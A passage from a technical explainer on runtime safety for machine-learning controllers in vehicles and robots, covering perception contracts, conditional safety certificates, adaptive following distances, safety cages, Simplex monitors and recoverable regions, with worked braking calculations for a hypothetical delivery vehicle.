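The delivery vehicle's distance sensor avoids part of this problem because it does not use a learned network. It can detect an obstacle in a lane that the camera reports as empty. The disagreement does not show which sensor is wrong, so the safe assumption is that the obstacle exists, even though this causes some unnecessary braking.

### Perception contracts and correction

Recent work tries to correct perception errors, rather than only raise an alarm, so that the vehicle can keep driving. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) starts from a perception contract, which specifies the outputs that the perception system may produce for each true state of the vehicle and its surroundings. The contract must include every output the system actually produces in the specified environments, and the vehicle must remain safe whichever permitted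 output the controller receives.

Researchers have used such contracts to analyse lane keeping and drone landing during development. They cannot apply them directly on the road, because the contract starts from the true state, which the vehicle doesn't know. Miao and colleagues therefore reverse it. For an output *y*, they look for every true state that could have produced it:

*M⁻¹(y) = { x : y is in M(x) }*

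Here *M(x)* is the set of outputs that the contract permits in state *x*. A neural network that also estimates its own uncertainty learns the reverse mapping from data, from an output to the states in which the contract permits it. The correction module picks the riskiest of these states and passes it to the controller. Suppose the delivery vehicle's camera reports a pedestrian at 20 m in fog, but the true distance could be anywhere from 14 to 24 m. The controller acts as if she were at 14 m, which is just enough distance to stop on a dry road.

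The team tested the method in simulation on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead. In 45 scenarios where errors by the perception networks had led to a safety violation, the correction prevented the violation in 33, or 73%. The corrected drives took 2.8% longer on average. Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 failures to the learned mapping, which did not always include the true state. The mathematical guarantee holds only if it always does. They could check this only against data, so the contract is subject to the same sample-size limits as any other learned component.

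The method also works best when the network detects an object but gets its distance wrong. If the network sometimes misses pedestrians in fog, it may report an empty lane when a pedestrian is right in front of the bumper. Assuming the riskiest state would then keep the vehicle stationary until the fog lifted, unless a second sensor could rule that state out.

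## Adjusting behaviour to current capabilities

A vehicle whose camera works badly in heavy rain can still drive safely if it slows down enough to match its reduced visibility. Dynamic capability assessment gives the planner the information to adjust speed or distance, ideally long before a safety cage would have to act.

### What the vehicle keeps track of

Schneider and colleagues separate internal influences on capability, such as faults and a shortage of computing power, from external ones, such as weather and the services of other machines. For the delivery vehicle, the most important influences are its sensors, its brakes, the road surface and any guarantees from partners.

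The planner needs to know how far ahead the vehicle's sensors can reliably detect a pedestrian. Engineers might define "reliably" as missing at most 1% of pedestrians and use an uncertainty wrapper to find the range at which that limit still holds. Braking ability is harder to know, because a vehicle seldom brakes at full force. Koopman and colleagues suggest that the vehicle may have to test its brakes now and then, and say that weighing the benefits of such self-tests against their drawbacks needs much more work.

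*Context-Aware Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) describes cars that use wheel slip to estimate how slippery the road is and adjust braking or following distance. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *VLM-CASE* that wheel slip only reveals the surface already under the tyres. A camera can recognise snow further ahead, but it has to infer grip from how the road looks.

Other systems could send the vehicle information that its own sensors can't provide, such as whether a hidden side street is empty or how hard the van ahead can brake. According to Schneider and colleagues, the lack of common formats and protocols for such messages is a significant obstacle. Without this information, the vehicle has to make worst-case assumptions about everything it can't measure.

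### How far to slow down

Suppose that heavy rain cuts the delivery vehicle's reliable view to 13 m. It must be able to stop within that distance *s*, so the stopping-distance formula now has to give a speed:

*v·t + v²/(2a) = s*, and therefore *v = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2a·s)*

On the wet road, the brakes manage 3 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 s:

*v = −0.9 + √(0.81 + 78) ≈ 8.0 m/s*

If the vehicle kept driving at 10 m/s and a pedestrian came into view 13 m ahead, it would hit her at about 6.3 m/s. At 8.0 m/s it could just stop in time if it braked at full force from the moment she appeared. To stop with a gentler 1.5 m/s², it could drive at no more than 5.8 m/s. The planner can choose between these two limits according to how likely a pedestrian is, and can reach either by slowing gently before the view shortens. For example, slowing from 10 to 8 m/s at 1 m/s² takes 2 s and 18 m.

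Engineers can calculate such limits in advance. The table gives example speed limits in m/s, assuming braking at 5 m/s² on a dry road and 2 m/s² on snow.

| Reliable view | Dry | Wet | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 12.7 | 10.1 | 8.4 |
| 13 m | 10.0 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| 8 m | 7.6 | 6.1 | 5.1 |

This is a simple case of planned degradation, in which engineers prepare a series of reduced modes for the machine to move through as it loses capabilities. The last mode might be to pull over and wait. Schneider and colleagues cite work on finding each component's degraded variants and on the sequence of steps for switching between configurations.

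### Conditional safety certificates

The table works as long as one manufacturer knows the whole vehicle. When machines from different manufacturers cooperate, it is possible that nobody has analysed that combination. Twenty models of tractor, twenty balers and ten sensors would make 4,000 combinations. With conditional safety certificates (ConSerts), each of the fifty products needs only one certificate.

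A ConSert lists the safety guarantees a product can give and, for each one, the demands its surroundings must meet. Safety experts or an authorised body check the argument behind the ConSert and issue it before the product goes into use. During operation, the machine only checks which demands are currently met. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) describes ConSerts as predefined certificates and contrasts them with a proposal by Priesterjahn and Tichy to carry out the hazard analysis itself at runtime.

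Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2021), in *WAP*, work through the example of a round baler, a machine that a tractor pulls across a field to roll up cut hay or straw. The baler sets the tractor's speed, steers it along the row of cut material using a scanner on the tractor's front, and stops it to eject each finished bale. Products that do this were already on sale, but only for fixed pairs of tractor and baler that the manufacturers had analysed together.

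One hazard is that the tractor starts moving by itself while it should be standing still. Severity and controllability get the worst rating wherever this happens, but exposure varies. Near houses, the analysis assumes that bystanders are at risk for 1 to 10% of the operating time, which calls for level d on the scale of the agricultural safety standard ISO 25119. Elsewhere the figure is 0.1 to 1%, and the less strict level c is enough. The baler's ConSert therefore offers three guarantees:

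| Guarantee | What the baler may do |
|---|---|
| High integrity | Use full automation |
| Medium integrity | Use full automation in certain areas only, or work with some restrictions |
| Default | Work without automated steering or moving off from standstill |

Simple yes-or-no logic connects the demands to the guarantees. In simplified form, the rules might be:

*high = D*

*medium = C and P*

Here *D* means that the tractor guarantees level d against starting by itself, *C* means that it guarantees level c, and *P* means that the satellite position and a map show it is away from houses. The default has no conditions, so it is always available.

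The evaluation starts with the machines that depend on no others. Suppose that one of the tractor's two speed sensors fails. The tractor checks its own condition, finds that it can now guarantee only level c, and passes this up to the baling application. The satellite receiver reports a position far from any house. The application combines the two results, drops from the high guarantee to the medium one and carries on. When the tractor reaches the edge of the field beside a playground, *P* becomes false and only the default remains. The application then returns the steering to the driver and caps the speed at, say, 5 km/h. (The fault and the speed are invented. In their 2024 paper, Schneider and colleagues give a maximum speed as an example of what the final guarantee can set, but no figure.)

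Two machines that are safe separately can be unsafe together, so someone has to be responsible for the combination. In the example, the manufacturers have agreed that the maker of the baling application is responsible. It has to analyse the hazards of the whole job, but it can rely on the tractor's guarantees without knowing how the tractor works inside.

The baler example illustrates the logic but is not a field trial. Schneider, Trapp and colleagues assume that the position check is safe. In practice, position is a weak point because a wrong map would relax the demand where people are present. They also describe ConSerts as not yet mature enough for everything they envisage.

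### Adapting the safe distance

A car following another on the motorway can use the same idea to adapt the parameters of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). In the approach of Koopman and colleagues, it switches between bounded regions of conditions and keeps the distance that is safe in the current region's worst case. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), behind a car that brakes at up to 1 g (9.8 m/s²), the distances include:

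| The follower's guaranteed braking | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| 0.6 g | 40.5 m |
| 0.5 g | 52.4 m |
| 0.3 g | 100.1 m |
| 0.05 g | 695.3 m |

They would add a region only if it shortens the distance substantially in a common situation and the car can tell when it applies. A car should also switch before conditions change, for example by slowing down ahead of a bridge in near-freezing weather. If it waits until the wheels slip, the distance it has kept may already be too short.

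Yang and colleagues built a system designed to anticipate in this way. Every 2 s, a vision-language model (a neural network that interprets images and answers in text) classifies the road surface as dry, wet or snowy and labels the weather, time of day and lighting. A table converts the surface into a friction value and the other labels into a visibility score. The friction value sets the braking term in the RSS formula, and poor visibility adds to the safe distance.

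The system also accounts for the fact that braking and steering share the same grip:

*√(aₓ² + a_y²) ≤ μ·g*

where *aₓ* is the braking, *a_y* the sideways acceleration in a bend, *μ* the friction coefficient and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. If the delivery vehicle drives at 8 m/s on snow through a bend with a radius of 50 m, the bend takes up 1.3 of the available 2 m/s². That leaves about 1.5 m/s² for braking, so a speed limit calculated for a straight road is too high.

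Yang and colleagues tested each controller in the CARLA simulator with 54 runs on dry, wet and snowy roads. In each run, a car ahead braked hard to a standstill. The run succeeded if the controlled car stopped safely behind it without leaving its lane.

| Controller | All runs | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| No safety limits | 51.9% | 5.6% |
| Language model tunes speed and distance, no safety limits | 75.9% | 50% |
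| Fixed safety limits | 81.5% | 50% |
| Adaptive safety limits | 100% | 100% |

With fixed limits, the car usually kept enough distance, but it failed on snow because it braked and steered too hard and slid out of its lane. The fixed limits assumed a dry road and a clear view, so the experiment shows that adapting is safer than wrongly assuming good conditions. The usual argument for adapting is that it saves time compared with limits that are always set for snow, but the experiment doesn't show how much time it saves.

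The simulation also made classification easier than it would be on real roads, where surfaces such as black ice and wet asphalt look alike but differ in friction. The training and test images came from the same simulator, and the team had calibrated the friction values to match it. Even so, the model mislabelled the road surface in 0.57% of test images, or about one wrong label every six minutes at one image every 2 s.

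### Warehouse simulations and the LOPAAS project

Most of the figures on efficiency come from warehouse studies. According to *Engineering Dynamic Risk and Capability Models to Improve Cooperation Efficiency* (2022), existing safety concepts either keep robots and people apart or stop the robot when its path crosses a worst-case danger zone around a worker. The software engineering institute Fraunhofer IESE worked with the Japanese company Hitachi to avoid some of these stops by combining ConSerts with SINADRA's risk estimates. The institute predicted that robots' moving time would fall by 20% in scenes where robots and people travel in similar directions. If such scenes made up 30% of a robot's moving time, the overall reduction would be 6%. The evaluation took place in simulation.

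*How robots in warehouses operate safely and efficiently*, by Fraunhofer's Institute for Cognitive Systems (IKS), describes another simulation with Hitachi, of automated forklifts at a blind corner. Sensors in the building act as a virtual traffic light, letting a forklift cross quickly if nobody is near. Forklifts that could benefit from the sensors crossed in about 30% less time on average, without any collisions. The simulated workers followed set paths and either gave way or ignored the forklift, whereas a real worker might hesitate, turn back or learn to rely on the system.

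The institute warns that relying on outside information creates new hazards. For example, the forklift must never take missing data from a failed sensor to mean that an aisle is empty, so it should speed up only after receiving a fresh "clear" message. Simulations of the wider warehouse also revealed hazards the team had not expected.

Both Fraunhofer institutes and the University of York developed a reference safety architecture in LOPAAS (Layers of Protection Architecture for Autonomous Systems), a three-year project meant to bring dynamic risk management to road vehicles. According to *On the road with autonomous vehicles* (Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, 2023), the architecture would let autonomous vehicles drive faster and more safely. The
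 partners were studying the safety concepts in scenarios for a highway pilot, which drives a private car on well-mapped motorways in simple weather. Rasmus Adler, who led the project at IESE, said that the approach already worked very well in warehouses and that Hitachi planned to equip its driverless forklifts with it.

When the project ended, Fraunhofer IESE (2024) reported the architecture and contributions to several standards documents, including ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles. In its motorway example, a car could respond more flexibly to a lorry that stops suddenly. It published no speeds, following distances or collision rates with this announcement, so faster and safer motorway driving remains an aim. *Dynamic Risk Managment for Autonomous Vehicles in Pedestrian Zones*, a project description from the robotics laboratory RRLab in Kaiserslautern, describes plans to evaluate such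 models on a real shuttle bus as well as in simulation.

### When adaptation goes wrong

The most dangerous error is a guarantee that overstates what the system can do. If the delivery vehicle's speed is set for braking at 3 m/s² but its worn tyres manage only 2 m/s² on the wet road, it drives at 8.0 m/s with a 13 m view and hits the pedestrian at about 4.6 m/s. Long chains of guarantees make such errors more likely. If a result depends on ten demands and each check is right 99% of the time, all ten are right only about 90% of the time, assuming independent errors. Yes-or-no logic hides this risk because it treats a demand that is barely met the same as one that is easily met. Schneider and colleagues see room for probabilistic logic, although it would be harder for an engineer to check than a short list of conditions.

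A machine can also switch back and forth between modes. If the reliable view on the wet road varies between 19 and 21 m and the vehicle always uses the next lower row of the table, its limit jumps between 8.0 and 10.1 m/s, which annoys passengers and confuses the driver behind. A common remedy is to lower the limit at once but raise it only after conditions have stayed better for, say, 10 s. Driving at 8 instead of 10 m/s for those 10 s adds about 2 s to the travel time.

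A subtler problem is double counting, because poor perception can both lower the capability estimate and raise the risk estimate. Schneider and colleagues warn that designers must divide this overlap carefully. Suppose the camera reports a pedestrian at 20 m, but rain makes the distance uncertain by 7 m. The capability assessment subtracts the 7 m and sets the speed limit at 8.0 m/s, which is based on a distance of 13 m. If the risk assessment subtracts the same 7 m again, the distance falls to 6 m and the vehicle slows unnecessarily to 5.2 m/s. It is worse if neither assessment subtracts the 7 m, because the vehicle then drives at 10.1 m/s and, if the pedestrian is really at 13 m, hits her at about 6.5 m/s. One solution is to account for how well the vehicle sees in the capability assessment and for what people may do in the risk assessment.

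### Whether adaptation makes the proof harder

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the rules, argues that they must become more permissive to be practical, for example by distinguishing between urban and motorway traffic or by allowing a car to swerve as well as brake. The objection is that every relaxation adds something to prove. Engineers using fixed parameters need to prove only that one distance is safe, but if the parameters adapt, they must also show that the car chooses the right ones and stays safe when it switches from one set to another.

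Koopman and colleagues try to keep the proof intact by confining the uncertainty to the choice of region. They do not put probability distributions into the RSS equations, because this could destroy much of the value of having a proof. They admit that they may seem only to have moved the uncertainty, but argue that it becomes easier to handle. The distance for an icy hill can then be calculated from mechanics, while evidence is used to judge whether the car is on one. They only sketch a method for weighing that evidence, and leave the mathematics of the transitions to future work.

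Transitions between conditions seem to be the hardest part. At 10 m/s, the delivery vehicle is safe 13 m from a stationary obstacle on a dry road, but needs 19.7 m on a wet one. If it is 13 m away when the road ahead turns out to be wet, it crashes, even though both distances are correct for their surfaces. For the same reason, the formal guarantee that Yang and colleagues claim holds only if the language model recognises the surface correctly and early enough.

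This is another reason to prefer a few proven settings to parameters that change continuously. Koopman and colleagues also suggest introducing these settings gradually. A manufacturer could start with a vehicle that drives below 20 km/h in most conditions, where it can stop quickly and collisions with pedestrians are less often fatal. It could then permit higher speeds in one set of conditions at a time, as engineers finish validating each.

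## Separating the emergency brake from the learned controller

The delivery vehicle's planner can slow down in rain or near a school, but the risk estimate it uses may be wrong. The emergency brake has to work even then. Engineers try to ensure this by separating the components that trigger the brake from those that drive. The main architectures differ in what the monitor checks, what takes over when it intervenes and how much extra equipment they need.

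### The safety bag

IEC 61508-7, the part of the functional-safety standard that describes individual techniques, introduced the safety bag as an external monitor that runs on an independent computer and is built to a different specification from the main computer's. It enforces safety, not correctness, so it brakes if the delivery vehicle gets closer to an obstacle than its stopping distance but does nothing if the vehicle turns into the wrong street. The 2010 edition calls it a "diverse monitor" and also covers a monitor that shares a computer with the function it checks, provided that the two remain independent.

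The different specification matters because a second copy of the same software adds little safety. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives three reasons. Nobody can show that the copy is safe either, a single cause can make both copies fail, and if engineers write two different versions, the vehicle has to decide which to follow when they disagree. The paper also notes that US aviation guidance discourages relying mainly on several versions of a program because the benefit is very hard to quantify. A safety bag avoids the third problem because it has a much narrower task and always takes priority.

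### What the cage does for the integrity level

Heckemann and colleagues' safety cage applies the same idea to cars. According to *Safely Entering the Deep*, they divide the function's possible states into a valid area, which they consider safe, and an invalid area, which can lead to a hazard. When the function is about to enter the invalid area, the cage starts an emergency stop or switches to a reduced mode. On a dry road, the delivery vehicle needs 13 m to stop from 10 m/s, so that speed is valid with an obstacle 20 m ahead but invalid with one 12 m ahead. At 12 m, 5 m/s is still valid because the vehicle can stop in 4 m.

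ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a safety requirement between two redundant elements if they are sufficiently independent. If the requirement "do not drive into people" has the highest integrity level, ASIL D, the cage can meet that level so that the complicated function does not have to.

The cage lowers the integrity level required of the learned controller only for the hazards that the cage can prevent. A forward-facing brake does nothing if the learned controller swerves into a cyclist alongside or brakes hard for no reason in front of a lorry. The manufacturer needs another safety function for each of these hazards, or the learned controller must still meet a high integrity level, which it can't do. A cage that covers every hazard may become so complicated that it loses its main advantage.

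*Safely Entering the Deep* describes workshops where engineers from the Swedish vehicle industry discussed another kind of cage, which checks the neural network's input instead of the vehicle's speed and distance. If the images are too unlike the training data, the cage hands control over to a "safe track" that contains no machine learning. Ferreira and colleagues found that detectors of unfamiliar input miss errors on familiar images. An input check has the same weakness, so it can supplement the brake but can't replace it.

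### Simplex, doer/checker and the plain brake

The Simplex architecture has three parts: an untrusted high-performance controller, a simpler fallback controller, and a monitor that switches control of the machine between them. Sha and colleagues proposed it in 1994 as a way to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. Later researchers used it to update control software on running systems, and then to constrain neural networks.

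The safety argument depends on the fallback controller and the monitor. Engineers work out the states from which the fallback can always recover, and the monitor has to switch to the fallback before the machine leaves those states. They need to know little about the high-performance controller beyond how far it can move the machine before the monitor's next check, so a manufacturer could retrain a neural network without repeating this part of the analysis.

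It is less clear how much the fallback must be able to do. In *Synergistic Redundancy*, Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022) define Simplex as two controllers that can each do the whole job. They object that nobody has yet built such a fallback for an autonomous vehicle without largely duplicating its driving software. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) also accept a fallback that only stops the machine. Under this broader definition, the delivery vehicle's emergency brake is a very small Simplex system, and the 2022 objection applies only to vehicles that have to keep driving.

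In the doer/checker pattern, the doer proposes an action and the checker tests it before it reaches the motors or brakes. Suppose the delivery vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s on a dry road, where it needs 13 m to stop, and is 13.5 m from an obstacle. If the learned controller, acting as the doer, proposes to hold that speed for another 0.1 s, the checker rejects the proposal because the vehicle would then be only 12.5 m away. A plain emergency brake that compares only the current distance with 13 m would allow the action and then brake too late, so its designers have to add a margin for the time between checks.

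Bansal and colleagues discuss a related approach, certified control, in which a monitor checks each proposed action against sensor data. The monitor intervenes only if an error affects what the vehicle is about to do. But it can also reject a safe action because of an error in producing the evidence for it.

| Architecture | What it checks | What it needs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain emergency brake | Current speed and distance | A distance sensor and a road where stopping is safe | Little equipment, but abrupt stops and no protection against steering errors |
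| Doer/checker | Each proposed action | Access to the proposals and a model of their effects | A more complex monitor, and a stop or backup plan after each rejection |
| Simplex | Whether the fallback can still recover | A fallback controller and an analysis of where it works | A second controller to develop and verify |
| Input cage | Whether the input resembles the training data | A detector and a safe track without machine learning | Alarms on harmless input, and missed errors on familiar input |

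The delivery vehicle can use the simplest option because it drives slowly and can usually stop where it is. Törngren and colleagues argue that on a motorway, stopping in the left lane or in a tunnel could be very dangerous. Their safety supervisor has one part that detects critical errors and takes control, and another that can drive to the roadside. The second part plans continuously, so it always has a manoeuvre ready. It also needs a simplified model of the surrounding traffic, which makes it much harder to verify than a threshold. The team had proposed this design but not yet built or tested it.

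### What happens if the brake uses the same camera

Suppose low sun blinds the delivery vehicle's camera, and the learned controller gets an image of an empty lane when a pedestrian is actually standing there. If the emergency brake uses the same camera, it does nothing and the vehicle hits the pedestrian at 10 m/s, even if the brake runs on its own computer and its software contains no mistakes.

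A smaller error is dangerous too. If the camera overestimates every distance by 5 m, the brake acts when the pedestrian is 8 m away instead of 13 m. The vehicle travels 3 m before the brakes take effect, slows over the remaining 5 m and hits her at about 7.1 m/s. The learned controller is likely to make the same mistake, so it probably won't have slowed down earlier.

Törngren and colleagues therefore want the supervisor to have its own sensors, which they envisage developing from those in today's active safety systems. Their design also gives the supervisor the main channel's object list and planned path to help it find contradictions, such as an obstacle that its own sensor detects but the list omits. But if engineers save money by using the main channel's list instead of separate sensors, they remove the independence that the safety argument depends on.

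A separate sensor can make its own mistakes, such as reacting to spray or dust. Törngren and colleagues warn that simpler, more defensive perception may cause new hazards through false detections. They leave open how far a supervisor can make up for the main channel's limited perception, as opposed to its hardware faults and programming errors. This matters because a learned controller may miss a pedestrian without any such fault or error.

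### Computer, power and priority

The brake's software also has to keep running when the learned controller crashes or overloads its computer. Developers optimize neural network software for average response time, and its slowest responses can take much longer than the average. If the learned controller's workload delays the delivery vehicle's brake by 0.2 s, the vehicle travels another 2 m before braking and hits a pedestrian at about 4.5 m/s.

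Bansal and colleagues list three ways to prevent such interference:

- separate computers for the two layers
- separate groups of processor cores on one computer, each with its own software
- a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer's processors, memory and connections between several operating systems

Running the emergency brake and the learned controller on separate computers gives the clearest independence, but the extra hardware takes up space, adds weight and uses electricity. A hypervisor lets them share hardware, but both then depend on the hypervisor and usually on the same chip. Engineers have to show that the learned controller cannot take processor time or memory from the emergency brake, even when the controller malfunctions.

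A shared power supply is easy to overlook. If one fuse supplies the camera, the distance sensor and both computers, a single short circuit disables everything that could have stopped the delivery vehicle. The safety cage needs its own power supply, or brakes that engage when the power fails. The cage and the learned controller may still share the brake discs and tyres. Törngren and colleagues assume that the vehicle can compensate for most faults in its steering and brakes, but not for a flat tyre.

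Finally, the cage's command must always override the learned controller's. If the controller can send "release the brakes" directly to the brakes, it can cancel an emergency stop. It is better to send all its commands through the cage, which can block them, but the cage could then become a single point of failure. Törngren and colleagues suggest that the supervisor should regularly signal to the main channel that it is working, and that the main channel should stop the vehicle safely if the signal disappears. This is cheaper than a second supervisor, but it relies on the main channel still working when the supervisor fails.

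### Two domains on one chip

Nesti and colleagues built and evaluated a Simplex system that uses a hypervisor. They put the neural network and an ordinary Linux system in a "rich" domain, which they treat as untrustworthy. The monitor and fallback controller run in a separate "safe" domain, which reads the sensors they need and controls the motors. The hypervisor reserves memory and processors for each domain and lets the two domains exchange data through fixed channels. The neural network can only request an action, because it has no direct connection to the motors.

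In the first experiment, a motor turned a horizontal arm with a pole swinging freely at its end, and the controllers had to keep the pole upright. A small neural network did this in normal operation, with a conventional controller as the fallback. Every 2 ms the monitor calculated an index that is 0 when the pole is balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the team expects the fallback to recover. It also checked whether the neural network was still sending fresh commands. When someone pushed the pole hard, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the fallback, which brought the pole back, and the network then resumed control.

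The second experiment used a four-wheeled rover in a laboratory corridor about 20 m long with two bends. A laser scanner (lidar) supplied distances to the front and both sides. The monitor defined three zones around the rover: in the first it capped the speed at 1.5 m/s, in the second at 1 m/s, and in the third it stopped the rover until an operator released it. The team tested the zones in three ways:

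- They sent the rover towards a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s, and the zones slowed it early enough to avoid a collision.
- They threw a cardboard box in front of it, and the monitor triggered a stop within one 100 ms scanner cycle.
- They simulated an attack that doubled the neural network's speed commands. The rover swayed more and the zones limited its speed several times, but it reached the end of the corridor without a safety stop.

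| Measurement | Result | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum: calculating the index | 0.17 to 0.38 µs | 2 ms |
| Pendulum: obtaining a command from the neural network | 0.29 to 3.98 ms | 4 ms |
| Rover: message to the other domain and back | At most 10 µs in over 99% of 10,000 trials | 100 ms |
| Rover: full cycle, including the neural network | Within the limit in 3,000 measurements | 100 ms |

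The monitor itself takes almost no time to run. The pendulum's neural network comes much closer to the time limit, and its slowest response in 10,000 left only 24 µs, or 0.6% of the cycle. A longer test might well include a response that comes too late. The pendulum would still be safe, because the monitor switches to the fallback when a command is missing, but the fallback would run more often.

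The experiments are good evidence that two domains can share a chip and still exchange data on time, but much weaker evidence about perception. The rover uses its camera only to recognise a printed code at the end of the corridor. The neural network steers by the same three laser distances that the monitor uses, and it receives them from the safe domain. If the scanner missed an obstacle, both would therefore miss it too. The team recorded no missed obstacles or false stops, and recommends adding a component that detects sensor faults.

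Nesti and colleagues made the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a corridor only 2 m wide. They consider the small zones sufficient because the neural network's output never exceeds 1 m/s, but the simulated attack removed that limit. Although the rover got through the corridor, engineers would want the monitor to enforce any limit that the safety argument relies on.

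In principle, the pendulum's monitor should predict the next state, since one bad command could take the pole beyond recovery before the next check. The team left this prediction out because time was short and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. They varied the parameters of their pendulum model by 5% and found no state inside the estimated region from which the fallback failed, though they acknowledge that sampling can't guarantee there are none.

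Nesti and colleagues report that each of the rover's sensors needs a particular port, so they had to divide the ports between the domains, which made testing harder. The rover's safe domain runs a reduced version of Linux and ROS 2, a widely used collection of robot software, which sometimes behaved unexpectedly. This software contains far more code than an engineer could check completely, so the rover demonstrates the architecture better than it demonstrates a simple, verifiable cage. Three of the seven researchers have financial ties to the company that makes the hypervisor. Others can easily repeat the timing measurements, but an independent test of the isolation would be more convincing.

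### A second obstacle detector

Synergistic Redundancy, an architecture by Bansal and colleagues, addresses missed obstacles more directly. Its mission layer is Apollo 5.0, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. Its safety layer uses a conventional geometric algorithm that groups laser measurements into obstacles without identifying them. The team considers it a mistake to use one neural network to both detect and identify obstacles, because difficulty identifying an object can cause the network to miss it.

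The algorithm's main advantage is that engineers can calculate when it must detect something. For the simulated scanner, it always detects an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* (both in metres) if

*y ≥ 0.037x − 0.034*

The back of a saloon car, 0.75 m high, meets this condition up to 21.2 m away. With a safety margin of 0.1 m, a braking deceleration of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 s, the car may drive at up to 17.71 m/s. The guarantee also requires clear air and an obstacle wide enough for the laser beams to hit. The team estimates that in dense fog the car should drive at no more than a tenth of its safe speed in clear weather.

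With this scanner, the delivery vehicle might not stop in time for a person lying in the road. By the formula, the scanner would be certain to detect a person whose body is 0.3 m high only from 9.0 m away, but the vehicle needs 13 m to stop from 10 m/s. It would have to slow to about 8.1 m/s to be sure of stopping in time. Nobody could calculate a comparable limit for the camera's neural network, which might detect the person at 50 m or not at all.

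The team simulated a car approaching a stationary vehicle at eight speeds and from ten distances, repeating each combination ten times. They made the safety layer behave as if Apollo had failed to detect the vehicle. At speeds below 17.71 m/s, the outcomes matched those of an ideal emergency brake applied from the start. Some combinations still ended in a collision because no brake could have stopped the car in the distance available. Above that speed, the system often stopped the car in time, but this was not guaranteed.

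The result supports the calculated limit, but the test conditions were favorable. The team used one type of obstacle in clear conditions, and produced the fault artificially instead of finding images that misled Apollo. Both layers also ran on the same computer, so the test did not cover isolation between them. The 10 ms delay in the formula was also too short, since the team measured up to 38 ms for obstacle detection and up to 10 ms for fault handling. Correcting this lowers the limit only slightly, to about 17.4 m/s, but the real delay of the brakes would lower it further.

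The safety layer was still much faster than the mission layer. Its obstacle detection took 7 ms on average, while one step of Apollo's perception took 69 ms. Bansal and colleagues suggest using its early results to choose which parts of the image the neural network processes first. This leaves the guarantee intact because the safety layer does not rely on the neural network when it brakes for a missed obstacle.

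The safety layer intervenes only if Apollo has missed an obstacle. If Apollo detects a deer and drives into it anyway, the layer does not brake, because it can't determine whether hitting the deer is better than swerving into another car or stopping in front of one. This avoids some harmful interventions, but leaves the car unprotected if Apollo detects a pedestrian and then plans a bad path. The delivery vehicle's cage brakes for a pedestrian whether or not the controller has detected her, which is the better choice for a slow vehicle that can usually stop safely.

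### Designs from industry

Fraunhofer IKS also developed an "AI Safety Envelope" for Hitachi's industrial robots. The institute's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a simulated robot arm that moves a workpiece to a target while a person enters its workspace in different ways. The arm's movement planner was trained by trial and error, which doesn't guarantee that its movements are safe. The institute started from a list of general AI risks, selected those that applied and added protective measures that check or restrict the planner while it runs.

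It then simulated 10,000 scenarios and counted how many the arm completed safely and how many successfully. Each measure made the arm safer, and all of them together worked better than any one alone. The envelope sometimes intervened when the arm would have finished safely by itself. Fraunhofer IKS calls the loss of productivity acceptable, but its account gives neither the safety rate nor the success rate, so readers can't judge the trade-off. Hitachi describes the results as a basis for practical implementation, but that is still some way from having a robot work beside people.

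General Motors and Waymo, the robotaxi company, described similar arrangements in safety reports that Törngren and colleagues examined in 2018. The reports describe independent systems for avoiding collisions and duplicates of all critical subsystems. They give little detail on how the vehicle resolves a disagreement between the duplicates, which a safety engineer would most want to check.

Mobileye's published design has three parts, called primary, guardian and fallback. The guardian checks the primary's answer, and if the guardian rejects it, the vehicle uses the fallback's answer. The structure resembles Simplex and tolerates a mistake by any one part. For example, if the guardian wrongly rejects a good answer, the fallback still supplies another good one. Two simultaneous mistakes can defeat the design, so its benefit depends on whether the parts fail independently. Mobileye tries to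 make failures independent partly by building one picture of the surroundings from cameras and another from radar and lidar.

Some newer cars combine a rule-based safety system with an end-to-end model, a single neural network that turns sensor data into a driving path. Nvidia announced in January 2026 that its driver-assistance software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses an end-to-end system for driving and a parallel, conventionally programmed system as a guardrail. The idea has therefore reached a production car, but this is the company's description of its own product. A driver also supervises the CLA and can correct mistakes that both systems miss, so a good accident record would not show that the guardrail works without a driver. To show that, Nvidia would have to report how often the conventional system intervened, how often it was right to intervene and what it missed.

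## Deciding when the cage takes over and what it does then

A cage has to act early enough to prevent harm without interrupting a learned controller that is driving well. The usual rule is to leave the learned controller in charge as long as the fallback could still prevent harm by taking over at the next check.

### The recoverable region

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the fallback controller can bring the machine to a safe state without breaking a limit on the way. For the delivery vehicle's emergency brake, a state consists of the distance *d* to the obstacle and the speed *v*, and the region contains every combination with *d ≥ v·t + v²/(2a)*. With a pedestrian 20 m ahead, a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s is well inside the region on a dry road (13 m to stop) but only just inside on a wet one (19.7 m).

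For most machines, the region doesn't follow from one line of mechanics. Engineers then have three main ways of finding it.

Lyapunov analysis involves finding a quantity, similar to energy, that never increases while the fallback is in control. Suppose the delivery vehicle also has a fallback that steers it back to the middle of its lane, and the vehicle must stay within 1 m of the middle. Let *y* be its offset in metres and *w* the speed in m/s at which it drifts outwards, and let the fallback produce a sideways acceleration of *−y − 2w*. The quantity *V = y² + w²* then changes at a rate of *−4w²*, so it never increases. If *V* is below 1 when the fallback takes over, it stays below 1, and the offset can't reach 1 m. An offset of 0.6 m with a drift of 0.7 m/s gives *V* = 0.85, so recovery is certain. An offset of 0.8 m with the same drift gives *V* = 1.13, which doesn't guarantee recovery,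 although the vehicle would turn back at 0.94 m. A cage that relies on *V* therefore takes over earlier than it has to.

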